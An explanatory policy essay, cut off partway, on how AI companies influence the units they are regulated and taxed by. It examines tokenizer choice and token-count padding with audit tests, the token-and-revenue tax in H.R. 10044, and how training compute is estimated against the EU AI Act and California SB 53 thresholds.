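# When AI companies define the units by which they are regulated

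## How AI rules came to depend on figures that companies supply

Governments that tax or regulate artificial intelligence must write their rules in some unit. A safety law may apply only above a certain amount of computation, a tax may depend on how much text a company's models process, and a reporting duty may begin once an event counts as a serious incident. The regulated company often helps determine the figure. Representative Greg Casar of Texas faced this problem in August 2026, when he proposed a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. In an interview in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said the second measure was meant to stop companies "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token".

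A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as one item. Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked how anyone would identify a single token.

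Training compute, another common unit, is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a total, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations a second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. About 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week would reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers and regulators use to compare models.

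### Four powers over a figure

A company can shape a regulatory figure at four points. It may define the unit, as a developer does when it decides what its models treat as one token. It may choose the counting rule, which sets what to include and how to estimate anything not measured directly. It may do the counting, on its own machines and from its own logs. And it may decide what to disclose and when, so a regulator may receive a total without the calculation behind it, or receive it only after the model is on sale.

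A company may hold some of these powers and not others. No AI developer controls the definition of an arithmetic operation, so a developer's influence over training compute figures lies in the rule for counting operations and in the count itself. A legislature may have defined what counts as an incident, but the company usually learns of the event first and is the first to judge whether it fits the definition. A government that takes over one power may therefore gain little. If it set an official definition of the token, for example, the totals would still be in the company's own logs.

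### Thresholds and the choice of counting rule

Many AI duties begin at a threshold, some value T. The duty applies if the measured value x is at least T. Legal texts seldom settle the counting rule completely, though, and several rules may fit the same words and give values x₁, x₂, … xₙ for the same model. If the company may choose among them, the duty applies only when

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ T.

If the company chooses which admissible rule to use, it can avoid regulation when at least one rule gives a value below the threshold T, but if the regulator chooses, it can regulate the company when at least one gives a value at or above T.

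Suppose a law applies at 100 units of training compute but does not say which computation counts. A company used 92 units in its main training run, 12 in later training that refined the finished model, and 14 in trial runs that it threw away. If only the main run counts, the law does not apply to the company. The law does apply if the later training also counts, which brings the total to 104, or if the trial runs count as well, which brings it to 118. A competitor that used three times as much computation at every stage would have a total of 276, 312 or 354, so the law would apply to it on all three readings.

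So ambiguity in the count matters only near the threshold. In this example the widest count is 1.28 times the narrowest, so a company with the same mix of work can gain from the choice if its narrowest figure is between about 78 and 100. Heim and Koessler use a similar argument to play down the lack of a standard method for measuring training compute. When they wrote, the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and they concluded that the exact details of the method were not critical. At that pace, a developer's largest models would pass through the range from 78 to 100 in a little over nine weeks. The argument is sound for a developer that is rapidly increasing its compute, but much weaker for one that has a reason to stop just below the threshold.

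A tax offers no such protection, because the amount due changes with the count at every level. Reporting 92 units instead of 118 would cut the tax by 22%, however large the company. Casar's remedy of taking the higher of two measures counteracts the minimum in the formula above, because the company has to bring down both figures to lower its tax, and redefining the token does not change its revenue.

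### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Even if everyone agreed on how to count training compute, they could still disagree about whether the count is useful. Regulators want to limit the harm that very capable models might do. Since nobody can measure that harm in advance, the law relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a proxy because it correlates with capability, costs little to calculate, and can be estimated by a developer before training starts. They concede that it is imperfect. Some high-compute models pose little danger, some low-compute models pose a good deal, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

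Proxies also tend to get worse once something depends on them. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it "for control purposes". The term "Goodhart's law" is now used more broadly to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for moving it.

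*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of how this happens. A regulator cannot observe its goal G, so it uses a proxy M and permits whatever scores M ≥ c, where c is a cut-off it picks. If M is G plus random noise, the highest scores are partly due to lucky noise, and the true G in those cases is on average lower than M suggests. This "regressional" effect needs no misconduct and occurs with any inexact measure. An "extremal" effect appears when selection reaches cases unlike those from which the regulator learned the relation between M and G. For example, a link between compute and danger in small models might fail in very large ones. In the "causal" variety, the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when a planner builds so many windmills in a windy place that they change the wind, which is the paper's example. The "adversarial"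 variety, in which another party with its own aims knows which metric the regulator uses and tries to influence it, is the most relevant to regulated companies.

The damage from optimising a proxy depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the case in which the two are statistically dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that this dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both the goal and the gap are very rare. When extreme gaps are more common, they construct an example in which the proxy is over-optimised. A regulator therefore needs to know how badly a proxy can mislead in the worst cases, which cannot be judged from a good average correlation.

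Companies can make a proxy less reliable even when they comply in good faith. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* that American regulators once required containers for medicines and hazardous household products to pass a test of child resistance. Manufacturers complied, but adults struggled to open the bottles and left them open, which raised the risk of child poisoning. The standard did not cover adults as well until years later. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out a further complication for AI, which is that its tests come from the same commercial world as its models.

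### False reports, design to the threshold and honest disagreement

In the earlier example, the company's report of 92 units against a threshold of 100 could have three quite different explanations.

A company may knowingly report a false figure. For example, it may report 92 when its logs show 104 and the regulator has said that later training counts. Inspection and punishment help in such cases. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) lists penalties for falsified data, protection for whistleblowers, and independent measurement of at least some of the data.

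Or the company may have designed its work to stay under the threshold. The law counts only the main run, so the company moves 12 units of a planned 104-unit main run into later training. The figure of 92 is now true, and an auditor will confirm it. Coglianese's essay calls this "teaching to the test" and treats it separately from fraud. The firm satisfies the letter of the rule at the expense of its purpose, though he sees nothing intrinsically wrong with wanting to comply at the lowest cost. Fixing the problem requires changing the measure itself, through a broader count, a second measure or a test whose details the company cannot predict.

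Compliance can be hard to distinguish from cheating. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes how makers of heavy diesel truck engines in the 1990s had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test that averaged results over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Their engines passed, and the laboratory results were accurate. But after some time on the road, the onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for responsiveness instead of low emissions.

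The last possibility is that the company honestly disagrees about an unclear rule and reports 92 because it believes that later training does not count. An explanatory recital of the EU's AI Act suggests adding up the computation from all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Heim and Koessler, then both researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would leave fine-tuning out because the research linking compute to performance covers only the main training run, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total (14% in one of the highest cases they knew of), and downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they also report that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which gives a regulator a fair reason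 to count that stage. The regulator has to address such disagreements by publishing a counting rule and revising it as training methods change, rather than by imposing fines.

The regulator sees the same figure, 92, in all three cases, so it cannot tell them apart without seeing how the company calculated it. Control over what is disclosed therefore matters more than it first appears.

### Why regulators let companies do the measuring

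Governments accepted companies' figures before they began regulating AI. Bamberger (2006), in the *Duke Law Journal*, described regulators in fields from capital markets to data security who set broad goals and gave firms wide discretion to interpret them, because the risks varied so much between firms.

Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation where firms differ and results are costly to measure. Under this approach, a firm must analyse its own risks, write a plan, and usually carry it out and keep records. The firm knows most about its own operations, and it can adapt its methods without waiting for a new rule. Prescribing a technology suits an industry whose firms are alike and whose methods are stable, while prescribing a result works if the government can measure results at reasonable cost.

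Their clearest example is food. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is of little use for detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant identifies the points in its process where it can control contamination, sets its own limit for each point, monitors the limits and records what it does when one is exceeded. The department can inspect the records and take samples, and it runs its own tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. It could not rely on these tests alone, because samples are few and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite a fall in foodborne illness after such rules came in.

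Coglianese and Crum think AI fits the same description. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, the models change quickly and have many uses, and regulators may find harmful outputs too numerous or too ill-defined to monitor. A fixed official unit would also become outdated. Heim and Koessler note that regulators could have reason to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, or to raise it if evidence shows that models above it are harmless.

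This case is stronger for some units than for others. Heim and Koessler point out that the firms that rent out computing power can check how much of it a developer used without revealing the developer's secrets, so regulators need not take the developer's word for its training compute. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI braking system could take the same test as any other brakes. The company's advantage in knowledge is greatest for open-ended judgments, such as what a general-purpose model might help a malicious user to do, and these are also the hardest for an outsider to check.

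Knowing more than the regulator does not give a company a reason to share what it knows, or even to find out more. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a firm that sees a 10% chance that studying its own processes will reveal a saving of $1 million. The firm will do the study if it costs less than $100,000. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a problem that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm prefers not to do it. An AI developer faces a similar choice if a test for dangerous abilities could lead to a requirement to add expensive safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that in such cases the government must require the analysis as well as the remedy, and must be able to evaluate the data itself. The ability to evaluate the data is hard to acquire. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors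 in every plant under its jurisdiction, but a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that they typically lacked the expertise to judge the plants' plans.

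## Tokens as a unit for bills and taxes

AI companies already charge many customers by the token. Casar argued in The American Prospect that tokens can be taxed because companies track usage to bill their largest customers. A tax could rely on this existing metering, but the companies control it, and each one decides what a token is.

### Why the same text gives different counts

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and passes the model a number for each one. Most developers build this list with byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats until the list reaches the size the developer chose. A common English word usually becomes one token,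 while a rare name takes several.

The developer's choices of vocabulary size and sample text therefore affect every later count. A larger vocabulary holds more whole words, so the same text produces fewer tokens. A language that is scarce in the sample gets few joined pieces, so its text breaks into many small ones. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want governments to take token taxes seriously, but they concede that tokens "are not a standard unit of measurement", because the count varies with both the tokenizer and the language.

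OpenAI published figures for such a change when it released its GPT-4o model with a new tokenizer in May 2024. A short greeting in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, the Hindi version from 90 to 31 and the English version from 27 to 24. Under the old tokenizer the Gujarati greeting took more than five times as many tokens as the English one, and under the new tokenizer about 1.4 times as many. The change had a sound technical purpose, since fewer tokens mean fewer steps for the model. But a government with a flat charge per token would have lost 77% of its revenue from the Gujarati greeting and 11% from the English one, although nobody had written anything different. (A new tokenizer also shifts a model's loss per token, which complicates limits written in terms of loss.)

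Even with a single tokenizer, the same text can be counted as different numbers of tokens, because the vocabulary contains short pieces as well as the longer ones built from them. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The company could tell the customer that the model had used four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would see the same word either way. In a similar example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), the customer pays for seven tokens instead of four for the answer "Tangier, Morocco".

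Openly changing the tokenizer and misreporting the count can have the same effect on a total, but they call for different remedies.

### Why a seller gains from a longer count

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* treats the sale of AI text as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the customer (the principal) pays the AI provider (the agent) for work that the customer cannot fully observe. In most such models, the principal designs the contract to encourage the agent to behave well. Here the provider sets the price and the terms, which leaves the customer with little leverage.

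Suppose the model generates n tokens and the provider reports m. The provider charges a price p for each reported token and spends c, mostly on electricity, for each token it really generates. An honest provider earns (p − c)n. A provider that reports a longer count earns pm − cn − k, where k is the cost of working out what to report. It therefore gains from misreporting whenever

p(m − n) > k.

The generation cost c drops out because the extra tokens exist only on the invoice. The customer values the text, not how the provider split it into tokens, so their benefit stays the same while the price rises. In the simplest case, k is zero and any padding is profitable.

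Requiring a provider to show the probability its model assigned to every possible next token at each step would make cheating harder but would not prevent it. A customer who saw those probabilities could object to a split that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, under this kind of transparency, a provider cannot expect to find the longest plausible split of an answer in a reasonable amount of computing time. However, a provider can still profit from a shorter one. The researchers tested a proof of concept with models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. In many cases the simulated provider gained significantly without raising suspicion, and the additional revenue exceeded the cost k.

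These experiments show that companies have a motive and an opportunity to pad their bills, but not that any company has done so. A large provider would risk its reputation and its biggest accounts by doing this. Regulators should worry more that customers could not tell if it happened.

The paper proposes charging by the character. A provider has no reason to misreport tokens only if every way of splitting a text costs the customer the same. Single characters are also tokens in the vocabulary, so any text can be split into separate characters, and a token must therefore cost as much as the characters in it. If every character has the same price, the provider must charge a flat rate per character. "Damascus" would then cost the price of eight characters, whether the provider reports two tokens or four.

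Charging by the character would make some tokens more profitable than others. A model uses roughly the same energy to generate a one-character token as a ten-character token, but the provider would earn ten times as much from the longer one. Artola Velasco and colleagues give a rule that lets a provider keep its average margin. If its tokens average four characters, for example, it would replace a price of $10 per million tokens with one of $2.50 per million characters.

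Characters also have an advantage for governments, because anyone can count them and no AI company defines them. But they are not neutral between languages, since Chinese usually needs far fewer characters than English for the same content. They also help only when the customer can see all the text. Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a customer who sees only the answer cannot count the characters in the reasoning.

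### What an audit can detect

If prices stay as they are, someone has to check the token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token* describes a test for a trusted third party that can see the model's next-token probabilities. The auditor sends the provider prompts and receives an answer and a token count for each. It then uses the probabilities to estimate the average number of tokens the model would use to write exactly that answer. The evidence from each answer, E, is the difference between the reported count and this estimate.

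One large difference proves little, since an honest model sometimes splits a word in an unusual way. The auditor therefore combines the evidence as it comes in. It starts with a score M of 1 and updates it after the i-th answer by the rule

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λᵢEᵢ),

where λ is a small number that sets how strongly the score reacts. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. If the provider adds tokens, E is positive on average and the score compounds like interest. The auditor accuses the provider once M passes 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false accusation. With α at 0.05 the score must reach 20. A score that starts at 1, never falls below zero and has no tendency to rise will ever reach 20 with a probability of at most one in twenty, so the auditor can go on testing for as long as it likes without increasing the risk to an honest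 company beyond that.

If λ = 0.1 and a provider adds exactly one token to every answer, the score grows by 10% with each answer and passes 20 at the 32nd. If the provider adds one token to every second answer, the auditor needs about twice as many answers. Real answers are noisier. In experiments with the same three families of models and several patterns of misreporting from the earlier paper, the test caught the dishonest provider after fewer than about 70 answers, while the rate of false accusations stayed below 5%. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, the test will eventually catch any misreporting that adds tokens on average, though small amounts of padding, which cost the customer least, take longest to find.

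Asking a model seventy questions takes little work, but getting access to its probabilities is harder. An auditor can obtain them for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but the developer of a closed model would have to hand them over or be compelled to. Artola Velasco and colleagues consider such access realistic and cite a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities see a high-risk system's source code once other checks have proved insufficient. That provision is meant for product safety, and a government that wanted access to check bills or tax returns would probably need a new one. Their test works about as well with approximate probabilities, which may make a compromise easier.

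The method is also less useful to a tax authority than to a customer, who wants to know whether the provider counted an answer correctly. A tax authority needs the total for a whole year, including answers that no auditor requested. It is also concerned about undercounting, while the test is designed to detect overcounting. An auditor could presumably reverse the comparison, but would still not learn how many answers the company had served. And if a developer openly adopts a tokenizer that produces fewer tokens, the test would find no error, because the reported counts are true.

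*Token Inflation*, a paper from May 2026, found that audits of token counts fail when the provider controls the evidence, and proposed tying the counts to trusted execution. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's operator and can produce signed proof of which program ran inside. If the program that generates the text also counts the tokens inside this environment, the company cannot alter the count afterwards. Irwin and colleagues recommend research on the same idea for tax purposes. They say it remains to be worked out how to keep users' text confidential while a third party verifies the count, how to avoid slowing the model down, and how to do this at the scale of a large AI service.

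### Taxing the count or taxing the price

A company that bills and pays tax by the token gains from a high count on its invoices and a low count on its tax return. Irwin and colleagues assume an adversary that overcharges its users while reporting fewer tokens to the authorities.

A legislature could remove much of this problem by requiring the billed and taxed token counts to match. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens and owes a levy of 50 cents per million. Hiding a million tokens from the tax authority would then save it 50 cents but lose it $10 in sales. It could still gain $9.50 per million by padding its invoices, but its customers have a reason to check for that. The requirement only works where invoices list a token count, which excludes free services and most flat-rate subscriptions.

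The match also doesn't help when the company changes the tokenizer. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a flat levy of under 50 cents per million tokens. If the levy were 50 cents, and a job's text came to 1.3 million tokens under a company's old tokenizer and 1.0 million under its new one, the levy on that job would fall from 65 cents to 50, a cut of 23%. The company could still charge $13 for the job by raising its price from $10 to $13 per million tokens, so the customer may not notice any change. A 3% tax on the sale would be 39 cents both times.

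A flat levy also adds proportionally more to the price of cheaper models. Fifty cents per million tokens is 5% of the price of a model that costs $10 per million and 50% of the price of one that costs $1. The developer of the cheaper model has much more to gain from a tokenizer with long tokens, so token counts are likely to become unreliable first for the models where the levy is largest relative to price.

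A tax on sales value avoids these problems but creates others, because companies do not always sell AI separately. Credits, per-user licences and bundled "unlimited AI" plans break the link between usage and cost, according to an interview in Fortune (2026) about efforts to standardise the measurement of token use. Suppose a company sells an office software subscription that includes an AI assistant for $30 a month. A 3% tax on AI revenue would be 45 cents if the company attributed $15 of the price to the assistant, and 15 cents if it attributed $5. Either attribution might be defensible, since customers never see a separate price. The company could also sell its AI cheaply to a sister company, which then sells it on as part of another product.

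Both kinds of tax have supporters in the industry. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay a 10% tax on token usage, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. Casar's bill uses both a token tax and an AI revenue tax, which *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists as separate options alongside taxes on data centres, chips and data.

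### How H.R. 10044 combines the two

Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026 with Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. Its official purpose is "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage" and to establish a Work Protection Administration within the Department of Labor (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). The agency would use the tax revenue to create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care.

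Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. The definition is broad enough to cover images and sound as well as text, and a company would probably not escape it by renaming its tokens. But letters, words and sentences are all discrete units of data, so the number of tokens in a given text still depends on the tokenizer.

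The bill's formula makes this less of a weakness than it would be under a flat levy. According to a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the token side of the tax starts from the fair market value of the tokens a company processes and not from their number. Call this value V. The other side starts from R, the amount the company receives for AI services plus the value of certain transactions with related companies, which deals with the sister company in the example above. When unemployment is low, the tax due is

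max(2% × V, 3% × R).

These rates apply while the unemployment measure U-4 is at or below 5%, and both rise as U-4 rises above that level. U-4 includes everyone in the ordinary unemployment count, plus people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. The government's Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure, so the company has no influence over this part of the calculation.

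At the starting rates, the token side is larger only if V is more than one and a half times R. A company that sells all its tokens at the market price and has no other AI revenue has V equal to R, so it pays on its revenue. If it sells AI services worth $100 million, it owes $3 million, because the token side comes to only $2 million.

The token side determines the tax when a company gives away or underprices a large part of what its models produce. Suppose a company processes tokens worth $100 million on the open market but reports only $40 million in AI revenue, because most of its users have free accounts or a bundled subscription. The revenue side gives $1.2 million and the token side $2 million, so the company owes $2 million. In the office software example, if a subscriber uses tokens worth $12 a month, the token side gives 24 cents. The company can then reduce its tax from 45 cents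 to 24 by attributing less of the price to AI, but no further. At these rates, the main protection is that the token measure limits how much a company can save by reporting less AI revenue, although Casar presented revenue as the safeguard against companies that redefine the token.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes the tax base as the value of the tokens companies sell, while PRIA describes it as the tokens they process. If only sold tokens count, answers to users with free accounts might not be taxed, and the token side of the tax would lose much of its purpose.

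"Fair market value" will be the harder term to apply. A company that lists its model at $10 per million tokens and sells to large customers at $6 has two market prices to choose from. A model used only inside the company's own products may have no market price. The company might also charge different prices for tokens the user sends, tokens the model writes, hidden reasoning, and text stored from an earlier request. PRIA reports that the Treasury would write the rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, so the choice among these prices need not be left to the taxpayer. The Treasury would still have to get the prices and volumes from the companies' records.

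A government that taxes tokens may borrow its definitions from the industry. The Linux Foundation, which hosts shared technology projects, has set up a Tokenomics Foundation whose governing board first met on 30 July 2026. One of its first tasks is publishing definitions of token value and density that cover input, output, reasoning and stored text. JPMorgan Chase and Accenture are among the companies taking part, according to Fortune. Large buyers like these are a useful check on sellers when the definitions are used for billing, since they lose money if a definition inflates the count. They would be a weaker check on a definition used for tax, because sellers would probably pass some of the tax on in their prices, so both sides would benefit from a low count.

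Open-weight models need a different rule because a company can run one on its own machines without buying tokens. According to the office of Rep. Greg Casar, the company that deploys such a model pays the bill's tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. The taxpayer must therefore state why it uses the model, which is harder to verify than a token count. For example, an employer that installs a model and then leaves vacancies unfilled could truthfully give several reasons for using it.

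### Checking the figures for a tax

Irwin and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for enforcing a token tax. Their tax is also a percentage of the price, paid by the AI company. It would apply only to final consumption, exempting AI that one business sells to another as an input. The customer's country would collect it, so a country without its own AI companies could raise revenue, and a developer could not reduce this tax by moving its data centres to a low-tax jurisdiction.

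Irwin and colleagues would require cloud companies to check developers' token counts. Many developers rent their computers from these companies, which already collect data on how much computing each client uses and for what kind of work. The cloud company would also log token usage, in a way that protects privacy, and compare its log with the developer's figures. At this stage the auditor would see only what goes into the model and what comes out.

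Where that comparison fails, the developer would pay a standard amount based on the average number of tokens that its type of model uses per request, with separate averages for different languages. The idea comes from the "norm taxes" in Norway's oil industry, where the state uses a standard value in place of the company's own. The auditor would then only need to confirm which model the developer used. However, a developer whose requests use more tokens than average would pay less under the norm than under an accurate count, so it would have no reason to help the auditor. Setting the norm well above the average would correct this. As a last resort, the law would require the developer to let an outside auditor inspect the generation process. The paper puts this option last because developers will object that it exposes their intellectual property.

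The order of these steps is sensible, but by the paper's own account only the last is available today. Nobody has yet solved how to verify token counts from the outside or worked out the norms. A government that passed a token tax now would have to start with the most intrusive kind of audit or trust the companies' figures.

The plan also depends on the cloud company being independent of the developer, but Google runs its own models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to such a company, but both logs would then come from the same taxpayer. Firms that run open-weight models on their own hardware have no cloud company to report on them. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how its owner uses it, though both are far from a working tax system.

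### Tokens, operations and economic value

Some would rather tax computation directly, at a set rate per FLOP. Irwin and colleagues call this one of the most serious alternatives, and they accept that FLOP may be easier to audit than tokens. Their main objection is that computation is an unstable measure of economic value. Suppose a model needs F operations to write the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then improves the software so that the same 1,000 tokens need only F/2. A FLOP tax would fall by half and a token tax would stay the same, although the website is worth as much as before and replaces as much human work.

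The example depends on the number of tokens staying fixed. If the developer had instead changed its tokenizer so that the same code took 770 tokens, a flat token levy would have fallen by 23%, even though the website would still have been worth the same. The levy would also fall if a model learned to reach an answer with less written reasoning. Equal numbers of tokens can also differ in value. A flat levy would be the same for a thousand tokens of small talk as for a thousand tokens of a contract that would have taken a lawyer all morning.

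Irwin and colleagues answer part of this by proposing separate rates for different families of models and, through the norms, for different languages. They are not very concerned about the tokenizer, because a token tax would encourage developers to make tokenization more efficient and so use less energy. That is a fair point about energy, but it does not help a government whose revenue is shrinking while the use of AI grows. Separate rates would help if officials revised them whenever a developer changed its tokenizer, but the developer would know about the change before the officials did. Irwin and colleagues are also open to combining a token tax with a FLOP tax, which would make it harder for developers to lower their total tax by changing one measure.

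A tax set as a percentage of the price is better than any of these. Customers pay more per token for a model that does more valuable work, and they will also accept a higher price per token if a tokenizer packs more text into each one. Despite their names, the proposals by Casar and by Irwin and colleagues both take this approach. They tax something closer to the value of AI sales than to a number of tokens, and they use the token count mainly to estimate that value where there is no separate sale.

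Many economists object to taxing AI use, whatever the unit. In the interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, the interviewer raised their argument that taxing something businesses need for production is less efficient than raising taxes on profits. Casar replied that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI would bring in more as unemployment grew. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution doubt that it would bring in enough. In their view, quoted by Leddy, a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope", and they would prefer a broad reform of how the United States taxes capital. Casar's reply assumes that the taxed quantity rises with the amount of work AI takes over. The value of AI sales might do so, as long as prices do not fall faster than use increases. A token count would also have to stay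 comparable whenever a new tokenizer changed the number of tokens in the same text.

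## Training compute as the trigger for legal duties

Legislators in Europe and California use training compute to decide which AI models trigger safety duties. As with tokens, companies do their own counting, and in Europe they also choose how to estimate the total.

### What each threshold triggers

The EU AI Act sets a systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. A developer whose model exceeds it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, added a lower threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Developers typically use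 about 10^23 operations to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Both thresholds leave room for judgment. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations does not count as general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. The Commission may designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, and a developer above that level may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and the developer cannot win it by citing its safeguards.

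Many companies build on somebody else's model, so the Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it must use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. Most such models have used more than 10^25 operations, so this substitute is usually stricter than a third of the actual figure, and a company gains no advantage from not knowing it.

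California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it in favour of the attempts that score best. A developer comes within the law as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, according to the definitions on a California Department of Technology page.

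Every such developer must publish a high-level transparency report. If it and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York, through its RAISE Act, and Illinois have enacted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the three states' laws and finds that they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

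### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run rather than counting each one. The Commission describes two ways to do this, one based on the model's design and the other on the use of the chips.

The first method suits models that use every parameter for every token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the training program works backwards to adjust the parameters. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore

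C ≈ 6 × P × D.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, a little below the threshold for general-purpose models. Developers have to count the operations in a training pass more carefully for some newer designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

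The second method multiplies the number of chips N, the time they ran L, their peak speed H and the share of that peak they achieved U:

C = N × L × H × U.

In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The developer had published the hours, but the Commission had to assume what share of peak speed the chips reached. It chose 50%, which gives a total of about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 30%, the total would be about 4 × 10^23.

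The choice makes no legal difference to that model, which is above 10^23 and far below 10^25 either way. It could determine whether a larger model reaches the 10^25 threshold. About 5.6 million H100 hours produce 10^25 operations at half of peak speed, and only 6 × 10^24 at 30%. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run cannot tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

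The two methods can also give different results when the inputs are correct. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. The Commission lets developers leave these repeated calculations out of the count. Recalculating everything adds about two operations to the six in the first formula, so a developer who multiplies chip-hours by the chips' total activity could get a figure a third higher than one who uses the formula.

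The number format used in training can also affect the compute total. Chips of the H100 generation can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so the same chips running for the same time can produce a much larger total in the 8-bit format.

### A 30% margin and a two-week deadline

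Developers may use any method to estimate training compute, provided that in their best judgment the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. The true total may therefore be as high as 1.3 times the reported figure, so a model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 may already have crossed the 10^25 threshold.

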